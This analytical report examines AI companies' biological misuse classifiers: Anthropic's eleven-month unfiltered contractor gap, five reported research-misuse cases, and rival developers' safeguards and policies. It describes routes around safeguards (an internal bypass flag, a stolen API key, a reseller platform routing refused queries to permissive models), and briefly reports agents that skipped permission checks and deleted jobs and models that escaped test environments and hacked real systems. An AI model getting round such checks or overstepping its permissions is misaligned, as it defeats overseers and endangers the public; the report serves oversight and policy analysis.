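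Anthropic's disclosures point mostly towards better engineering. At launch, before complaints had built up, it said it hoped to narrow the filter as soon as possible. It retrained the classifier on a more detailed list and kept the most dangerous subjects blocked. With its cybersecurity filters, by contrast, Anthropic changed what it allows. In September, it announced about 60% fewer interventions per session from those filters for users of its coding tool, partly because it had decided to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. In biology, it says professional research stayed off limits.

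The main reason for doubt is the smaller safety margin. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. In June, a dangerous request disguised as a patient's question or a homework exercise would probably have gone to the older model, because almost all biology requests did. Since August, the classifier has had to detect the danger in such requests.

The most useful evidence would be the share of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers each catch on the same test set, including requests disguised as medical or school questions. About 200 dangerous conversations for each version would be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% about four times in five. Anthropic tested the filters on Claude Opus 4 with thousands of prompts, so it could run this test. Publishing the result need not help attackers much, since it would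 not reveal the questions. OpenAI published the catch rate of its own biological monitor in 2025.

A classifier can still score misleadingly well on a fixed test if it was trained on similar material. It would help to know how long skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak in each version, under the same rules and for the same reward. Anthropic reported this kind of figure for its cybersecurity filters when it launched Fable 5, saying that more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had found no universal jailbreak.

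If engineering drives the changes, Anthropic should sometimes widen the filter again over several revisions, when tests find misses. Only ever narrowing it, soon after each wave of complaints, would look more like a retreat.

In June, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that it could detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Customers objected, and the company is building a system that stores the data on their own cloud infrastructure, where by default the customers' own staff would do any human review. In September, Anthropic began letting eligible business customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until that system is ready. The live classifiers still check these customers' conversations, but Anthropic cannot later search them for what the classifiers missed.

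## Unfiltered contractor traffic and the first reported biological misuse cases

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic kept its contractors' conversations but had no biological classifier checking them. The company disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July. On 10 September, it described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Until then, nearly all the public evidence about the classifiers had come from tests.

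### Eleven months without a filter

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, and outside vendors recruit many of these workers for Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access through the company's human-feedback platforms during the gap in filtering. They generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate fixed answers.

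The gap opened in the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so the classifiers had never covered the vendors' traffic. The cause was a flag, a setting on a request that controls how the system handles it. Anthropic meant this flag only for internal use, but the vendors' traffic carried it too. The flag switched off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so no such conversation reached a reviewer.

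Suppose the restaurant chain with the secret sauce gives its own cooks a login that skips the recipe checks, because they need to discuss the recipe. It then hires temporary staff through an agency and gives them the same login. Each week a manager reads a list of blocked questions. The list contains none from the temporary staff, whether or not they asked about the sauce, because their login skips the checks.

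Anthropic vetted the customers it exempted from the classifiers, but left the vetting of contractors to the vendors. Many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic wrote, using its label for people who might seek help with known chemical or biological weapons. In a footnote, it acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red teamer, whose work involves asking dangerous questions.

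The Next Web's account does not explain how Anthropic found the eleven-month gap in its main biological safeguard. In April 2026, an outsider told the company about a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. Given the timing, the tip may also have led Anthropic to the gap, since staff investigating the stolen key could easily have come across the flag, but this is a guess.

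### What the later review found

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could later have Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

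Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the red teamers. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from somebody with a real plan, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. By Anthropic's account, a red-teaming job was the obvious cover for an attacker, so it is odd that staff did not read the other 348. A search for harmful messages can also miss a person who asks many innocent-looking questions over several months.

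Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help would take weeks. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that someone might be stuck at one particular point, where a single exchange could make a substantial difference. The objection has some force for a trained scientist, but much less for a novice, who would get stuck again at the next step. A simpler reason to think the harm was small is that very few people want to make such weapons, and few of them are likely to have been among 50,000 people doing paid work for a vendor.

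The discovery led Anthropic to correct its previous safety report, from February 2026, which had rated the risk from known types of weapon as very low while the gap was still open. Anthropic wrote that this assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and changed the rating to low. The August report also raised the risk rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but for unrelated reasons involving cybersecurity tests.

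As thezvi points out, these labels have no strict definition, so it is hard to know how much worse "low" is than "very low". The correction was needed because the February report left out one route, so its rating could be wrong even if it assessed every other route correctly. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Five research projects

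The scientists in the five cases Anthropic described in September had bypassed the company's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and none of the cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos models.

| Research | Claude model | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Not named | Blocked the requests |
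| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models, in Anthropic's view |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 | Allowed it |
| Atlas of venom molecules, for designing painkillers and other drugs | Not named | Largely allowed it |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Not named | Largely allowed it |

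In the chikungunya case, a classifier blocked requests for help with the application in May 2026, but the work continued. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform hid their location and used a zero-retention service to hide what they wrote. Its developers had also built their own fallback, which used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

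Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them. The operator returned within days, then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit written results from the chikungunya research, so the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not say which rival model received the refused requests or whether it answered them.

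The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, at first using Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had kept at ASL-2 in May 2025. Anthropic argues that the classifiers on its stronger models led the researcher to use weaker ones, which gave mainly clerical help with planning and analysis. The researcher's move to Haiku 4.5, another weak model, after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 fits this explanation. But both models were also cheaper than the Opus models, and Anthropic does not report that the researcher tried a stronger model and was blocked.

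On Opus 5, by contrast, a customer of another reseller drafted a complete orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

The venom and toxin researchers were professionals working on new compounds, not novices seeking known weapons, so the classifiers worked as intended when they allowed the work. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from an unsupported region, so someone doing the same work in a supported region might still have an account.

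### Why Anthropic could not tell what the research was for

The text of a request often does not reveal its purpose, and the person asking may not know it either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even an honest answer about their intent would have been misleading.

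Anthropic saw warning signs in the case, including the military institute, the hidden locations and a researcher's instruction to keep the toxins' identity vague in progress reports. It wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that these signs were ambiguous. The pathogens circulate naturally and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and the US military funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but it can also mean that a scientist wants the best tool and lives in a country where access is restricted. To judge a case, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's funding and ties, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A classifier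 has no access to this information. An AI company's investigators may find some of it, but an intelligence agency is better placed to find the rest.

In a wider search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not say how many.

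Some news reports overstated what Anthropic had reported. The headline *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) described the research as attempts to build weapons, which Anthropic had not alleged. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) said the company had blocked efforts by "bad actors", including research that could have led to biological weapons. "Blocked" is also too strong, because although Anthropic eventually banned accounts in these cases, the classifiers are known to have stopped requests only in the chikungunya case.

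### Whether this was the missing incident

The five cases cannot have prompted the 2025 filters, which came first. They involved no known harm, and the public learned of them only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

The cases may have had more influence on the much wider filter that Anthropic put on Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Four of the five investigations or bans date from May. Anthropic has said it used its findings to improve the safeguards on its strongest models, and well-resourced attackers were part of its concern when it launched Fable 5. However, the company attributes the wide filter to test results, which could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help experts. Even if the cases did contribute, outsiders could not have known about them for another three months.

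The five cases show that trained scientists, some with state backing, want to use these models for sensitive biology and will go to considerable trouble to get access. Before September, that was mostly an assumption. The cases provide very little evidence about novices, whom Anthropic and OpenAI designed their first filters to stop, because none of the cases involved a novice.

There is also no sign that a filter prevented an attack. Anthropic would need evidence that someone planned one, needed Claude's help and could not get that help elsewhere. It has no evidence of a plan, and the chikungunya researchers' platform had another model available. Anthropic wrote that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats to which Claude was contributing.

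The reported misuse cases make the contractor gap look worse than it did in August, because people with advanced training in virology were using resellers, false identities and hidden locations to reach Claude. Until April 2026, such a person could have taken a job with a vendor and had access to an unfiltered model, with no record kept of flagged requests. The review found no sign that anyone did this.

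### Finding a missing safeguard without an accident

A fault in a biological classifier can go unnoticed because no catastrophic biological misuse has yet occurred to expose it. A driver whose brakes fail finds out at the next red light, but a sprinkler system with its valve closed looks the same as a working one until there is a fire. Fires are rare in any one building, so inspectors open the valve and check that water flows.

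Anthropic's August report also includes a fault that was discovered because it caused visible damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, describes how an employee whose AI use was not monitored by the company gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. The unfiltered contractor traffic caused no such disruption, so that gap could stay open for eleven months.

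Counting flags separately for each source of traffic would have shown within a week that something was wrong. In late 2025, Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged about 0.05% of queries in ordinary traffic, nearly all of them presumably harmless. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, or 200 a day. The contractors' true rate could have been quite different, and some of them may have used models without such classifiers. But even a tenth of that rate would produce 20 flags a day, and the log contained none. Staff could also have sent a known forbidden request through every route each day and checked that the system blocked it.

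Most of the companies' filter testing could not have found this fault, because bug bounties and red teams measure how hard it is to fool a classifier, and the contractors did not have to fool one. thezvi concludes there is a good chance that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers went around them without needing a jailbreak. Outside testers can find such faults if they look for them, as the UK AI Security Institute did with OpenAI's product in 2025.

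The same report describes filters that were supposed to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data. According to thezvi, the filters were misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. Anthropic first learned that models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests when it searched old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked the company in a letter whether it could affirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. Anthropic (2026) explains that it found a fourth incident, from January, only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no more.

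Such searches are expensive, and companies have an incentive not to make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when it knows of the incident. Anthropic published what it found, partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. By mid-August no rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards, which could mean that they had no such gaps or that they had not searched.

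Anthropic could review the contractors' conversations because it had stored them, and it listed data retention among the things it needs to detect biological misuse. Yet it now lets some business customers use Fable 5 without data retention. If Anthropic discovered that the classifiers had been off for one of those customers, it might have no conversations to review.

There was little outside review in the area where the gap occurred. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research but not its section on biology. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report was published. There is some evidence that such reviews are useful. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal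 use of AI, and found several new weaknesses without an accident having to reveal them. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

Audits are less effective than accidents at getting people to care, because an auditor can show only that a safeguard was missing, not that somebody got hurt. Most press coverage of the August report, including Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), led with misaligned models or an unreleased model called Model 2 rather than the 133 million unfiltered exchanges.

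## Rival developers, and safeguards that followed public harm

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their own rules led them to filter biological content in 2025, but companies are not impartial about their own motives. Other developers had models with similar abilities that summer, and not all of them had such a rule, so their choices partly test this explanation. Another comparison comes from OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which both added safeguards against non-biological harms after those harms had become a scandal.

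| Model | Released in 2025 | Rule in force | Biological safeguards at release | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | 1 August | Framework of February 2025 | Blocking, monitoring and account bans | Capability tests, but no figures on the safeguards |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | A draft for future models | No visible filter until 15 July | Nothing until 20 August |
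| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open weights) | 5 August | Preparedness Framework | Filtered training data and refusal training | Capability tests, including on a version retrained to be dangerous |

### Google's alert threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the first CBRN level if it can significantly help a person with few resources cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind also sets an earlier alert threshold so that a model does not pass the critical level unnoticed between rounds of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company must judge how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Before the general release of a model at the critical level, a body inside the company must approve a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk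 is acceptable.

Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several hypotheses at once, reached the alert threshold. The evidence was largely the judgement of eight internal and seven outside specialists, who worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches at some stages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) does not give their figures for this uplift. Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, so it prepared a safety case as if it had. This was slightly more than the framework strictly required, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made the same choice in the preceding weeks.

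Google published far less than Anthropic and OpenAI about whether its safeguards worked. It gave no catch rate, no false-positive rate and no account of the jailbreaks its testers had tried. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of four developers, criticizes Google for not even specifying that it used classifiers to block bad outputs.

Later outside tests suggest why such figures matter. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 prompts about dangerous or dual-use biology. The researchers, most of them at SecureBio, think a model should refuse all of these prompts from the general public. Google's ordinary Gemini 2.5 models refused only about one in ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which Google had reported precautionary safeguards, refused 45.5% in May 2026 and 73.5% on 2 July. A filter in Google's programming interface produced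 none of these refusals in May but nearly all of them in July. Google may have been relying on training and account reviews before then, but nobody could have learned that from its reports. The model answered harmless biology questions about as often as before, so the new filter seems to have affected ordinary users little.

### Grok 4 and a filter that came late

xAI (2025) published a draft framework on 20 February 2025. It applied only to models not yet in development, and it listed filters among the measures the company might use. Most of the limits were placeholders. For one virology test, the draft suggested a limit of 15%, although the best models already scored 35.4%. xAI promised an updated version within three months and took six.

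xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, Fortune reported on 17 July. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) describes getting the model to answer questions about chemical and biological weapons on 10 and 11 July without a jailbreak. By 15 July, according to the post, new filters blocked some chemical, biological and self-harm queries, but they looked like simple keyword filters and stopped none of the methods it describes.

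xAI published its evidence on 20 August. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names biology as the area of highest concern. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on the text questions from a virology test on which experts average 22.1%. By this time, xAI described its filters as AI models that covered narrow topics on all its products. In the final framework, xAI (2025) listed five steps towards a weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, on which its models should not give substantial help.

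Unlike the other companies, xAI did not define a level of biological ability at which filters are required. Its rule allows it to deploy a system that answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test. The rule is clear but not very demanding. A system that answers 4.9% of restricted questions would pass, and if each rephrasing of a question had an independent 4.9% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting an answer within 14 tries. In the tests by Marshall and colleagues, Grok 4.20 answered about 20% of the risky prompts in May 2026 and 32% in July. SecureBio had helped xAI write the internal test, but its questions differ from those in the Marshall tests, so these results do not establish that xAI broke its own limit.

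It is unclear why xAI added the filters in July 2025. They appeared within days of public criticism, which looks like a response to embarrassment, although nobody was known to have been harmed. But xAI had mentioned filters in February, so it may just have been late in adding them. Legal requirements may have influenced its model card and framework. The model card, which mentions customers in the EU, came out less than three weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. xAI (2025) then replaced its framework on 31 December, the day before California's law on such documents took effect.

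### Open-weight models, where the filter is optional

A misuse classifier works only if whoever runs the model also runs the classifier. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier or retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot ban these users, fix jailbreaks in their copies or take the copies back.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller sister model, it could not rely on filters, so it had to show that gpt-oss-120b was not dangerous enough to need them. It removed hazardous biology from the training data. It then imitated a well-equipped attacker by retraining the model to comply with harmful requests and improving its biology skills with expert data and web browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even this version did not reach High capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight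 LLMs* (2025) reports that it performed below o3 on average, though the release might still contribute some new biological risk.

The margin was thin, because OpenAI had placed o3 just below the High threshold. OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little because open models from China, including DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, already did nearly as well. Two of these came out while OpenAI was still testing. Every developer can make the same argument about the previous release, so open models can become much more capable through a series of steps that each look small.

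Open-weight developers are the closest thing to a comparison group without binding rules, and their models refused much less. Of those that Marshall and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 33.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model. Open weights do not fully explain a lack of safeguards, because Z.ai could still have filtered the version it hosts.

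The Chinese government did not insist on safeguards either. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers that officials did not regard the release of GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped it and did not. Developers of open-weight models can choose to add safeguards themselves. Reflection reported that Beam, its November 2026 open-weight model, refused or steered away from an average of 88.9% of harmful requests across several kinds of harm, but a user with the weights can train the model to stop doing this.

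These models also limit how much misuse other developers' filters can prevent. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, so a person whom Claude refuses can often get an answer elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or useful, and a weaker model may give worse help.

### Teenagers and distressed users at OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His case became public on 26 August, when his parents sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company's moderation system had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had intervened. The same day, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it would introduce parental controls.

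OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit and 171 days after Raine's death. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can restrict the teenager's use and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. The company also began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, several of them over suicides. In January 2026, OpenAI started estimating users' ages to apply its teenage settings automatically.

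OpenAI had anticipated this harm. Three weeks before the lawsuit, it published self-harm scores for GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case, as a comparison in the gpt-oss model card. On an older test, GPT-4o gave no unsafe replies about self-harm. On a newer, deliberately harder test with longer and more realistic conversations, 15% of its replies about suicidal intent were unsafe, as were 26.5% of its replies to requests for instructions. OpenAI therefore had a classifier and a warning before the scandal. Another chatbot company, Character.AI, had also faced a widely reported lawsuit in October 2024 over the death of a 14-year-old, but OpenAI added parental controls only after a family sued OpenAI itself.

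### Sexualized images at xAI

In late December 2025, people on Musk's social network, X, began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the results in public replies, so the harm became public almost as soon as it occurred. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make the same kinds of images.

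Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, about three weeks after the first wave of images, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. In early February, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to sexualize photographs of real people.

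xAI had also known about the danger. It listed a filter for child sexual abuse material in the Grok 4 card and again in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), both of which mainly concerned text. In August 2025, journalists had reported that its video tool would undress a celebrity. The company had named the worst form of the harm and built a filter against it, but had left a neighbouring product poorly protected.

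### How acting early differs from acting after a scandal

OpenAI and xAI both acted within about five weeks of the harm becoming public. Anthropic took twenty months to go from its first written rule to the filter on Claude Opus 4, but the filter was running on the day the model was released. The quick responses relied partly on earlier work, since OpenAI already had classifiers for self-harm and xAI could restrict a feature it had recently introduced.

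A known victim gives a company a clear target, but the resulting safeguard can be too narrow. Parental controls suit a teenager whose parents did not know what was happening, but they do nothing for an adult or for a teenager with a second account. X's ban on revealing clothing closely matched the pictures in the news. The designers of biological filters have to guess what to block, which leaves gaps. A systematic test by Marshall and colleagues found one that no incident had exposed. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one topic, which the researchers keep secret. That topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky prompts that the four strictest Claude models let through.

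The developer pays for the computing and engineering in all these cases, and the safeguards also burden some harmless users. Biologists are refused answers, and an adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager has to prove their age. Most of the people at risk in the image scandal were not the customers asking for the pictures, and the biological danger is similar in this respect. But the women in the photographs could recognize themselves, complain and find a regulator to act for them, which the possible victims of a future epidemic cannot do.

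Success is also easier to measure when the harm is common. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is enough conversations to test whether a change improves the replies. OpenAI reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, though it set the standard itself and cannot count any deaths it prevented. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, and researchers can repeat such a count after a fix. Biological filters have no similar baseline because there were no known attacks before companies introduced them.

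A company can weaken a biological filter without many people noticing. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their tests after a few weeks, GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's had hardly changed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that Google's changes to its mental health safeguards made headlines in the same period, whereas the researchers discovered the changes to its biology safeguards by running the benchmark again.

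Safeguards adopted after public harm can also be relaxed. On 14 October 2025, two weeks after the parental controls came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would relax, for adults, restrictions it had adopted because of mental health concerns. But he announced this publicly, while journalists and bereaved families were paying attention.

### What the cases can show about cause

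Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all documented biological safeguards on their strongest models between 22 May and 20 August 2025. No biological attack had prompted them, so a company does not need a triggering incident to act. It is much harder to establish that a written rule caused any of them to act.

The pattern fits the explanation that written rules lead companies to install safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had rules in force and safeguards ready at release, while xAI had only a draft and was late. But a company with cautious leaders is more likely both to write a rule and to install a filter, so caution may explain both. The four companies also faced the same EU deadline and could copy one another. Google and xAI acted after Anthropic had set an example, and open-weight developers differ from all four in their business, their capabilities and often their government.

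Comparing products from the same company removes some of these differences. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, under the same leaders, laws and public mood, but put only Opus 4 under ASL-3. In tests by Marshall and colleagues, Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the risky prompts and Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that the rule mattered, although Opus 4 had also scored higher on the dangerous tasks, and Anthropic might have guarded it more closely without a rule.

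OpenAI's framework made a release depend on safeguards in biology, and the company acted there before any known harm. The framework set no such condition for protecting distressed users, and OpenAI strengthened those protections after a death. This difference again suggests that rules matter, although executives may also fear a pandemic more than a series of individual tragedies, whatever their policies require. The two scandals are a biased sample because they became known when existing safeguards failed, while any harm that the older self-harm and child-abuse filters prevented left no case to study.

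A better test would be a company that had a dangerous model and a binding rule but no filter ready. None of these developers was in that position in 2025. xAI came closest. It released a model that outscored virologists and had no effective filter, but the relevant rule was still a draft and did not clearly apply to that model.

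## What keeps a safeguard in place, or weakens it, before any harm occurs

A company with a dangerous model and no adequate filter must give up sales or break any binding rule that requires such a filter. Anthropic came close to that choice in November 2026, when it held back new models because it judged its misuse classifiers too weak for them. It had already rewritten its policy by then, so it isn't clear that a rule made it wait.

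### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation for the AI industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps Anthropic had already taken, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models that delayed some launches. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). In that passage he did not name a model or give a test result that would end the pause.

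Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had different reasons for this delay and the release pause, though news reports tended to merge the two. The training delay was meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. He did not clearly say the same of the release pause, which came after a summer in which models from several companies had escaped their test environments and, in some cases, hacked real systems.

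He also did not say what kind of misuse the classifiers were failing to stop, and it could have been hacking rather than biology. The pause is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up some sales when its filters are weak, but only indirect evidence about its biological filters.

Anthropic probably gave up little by accepting the delays. It had released a new version of its strongest model earlier that month, so it had something to sell while it waited. Its shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently didn't see the delays as a disaster.

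### What was left of Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Williams and Freund's analysis shows that the new version preserved the biological safeguards better than most of the policy.

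| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models that could help people make known biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| Models that could help with more advanced weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, never defined in detail | At least ASL-3; anything stronger is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Classifiers | Not mentioned in the deployment criteria | Among the protections the company promises to maintain |
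| Safeguards not ready in time | An implied promise to pause | No promise to pause |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |

On paper, the promise to keep a biological classifier became firmer in 2026, but the promise to stop if stronger protection was not ready disappeared.

Anthropic's main reason was that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose influence over how the technology developed. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help.

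Another reason was that the old policy gave a company a motive to conclude that its model was still below a threshold, because if it declared the model above one, it might have had to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. Removing that penalty should make the company's risk assessments more candid, although it also means they have less effect on what the company does.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still expected the rewrite to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

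The burden of each measure explains Anthropic's choices better than the wording of its old promise does. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could sustain alone, and turned the measures it could not sustain alone into recommendations. A filter that existed only because of the old policy should have weakened after February 2026, but in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a much wider filter.

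On 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its log of policy changes. It had also changed its security rules shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. Fable 5's wide filter suggests that the new threshold did not loosen protection in practice, but a threshold is a weak constraint on a launch if the company can change it two weeks beforehand.

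None of this shows that the policy forced the November pause. Anthropic had clarified in April 2026 that it could pause development even when the policy did not require it. Williams and Freund thought it unclear whether the company would have to pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it had retained. Amodei presented his list of steps as voluntary.

Anthropic also made the opposite choice in June, when it released Fable 5 with a crude filter instead of waiting for a better one. The difference may have had a good technical reason, since blocking a whole subject does not help against a jailbreak that fools the classifier altogether. But the policy allowed both decisions, which suggests that it left the choice to the company's leaders.

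The evidence that a rule is binding would be stronger if a company published a pass mark in advance, a model missed it, and the company delayed the model even though its leaders had wanted to avoid a delay.

### When a rival releases without a filter

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

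The reasoning behind the clause is sound but incomplete. If an attacker can get the same help from a model without safeguards, a filter on ChatGPT prevents little misuse and still blocks biologists doing legitimate work.

However, the conditions get easier to meet as more capable unguarded models become available, which is when the conditions matter most. Each company then adds less to the danger by dropping its own filter, and can truthfully report that its decision made little difference. It is also easy to stay "more protective" than a rival with no filter. If OpenAI's filter stopped 90% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 10%, OpenAI's could fall to 11% and still be more protective. Only OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk would prevent that.

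The framework also allows a similar result in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the evidence on how well those companies protect them. The framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce that a rival's behaviour affected the decision.

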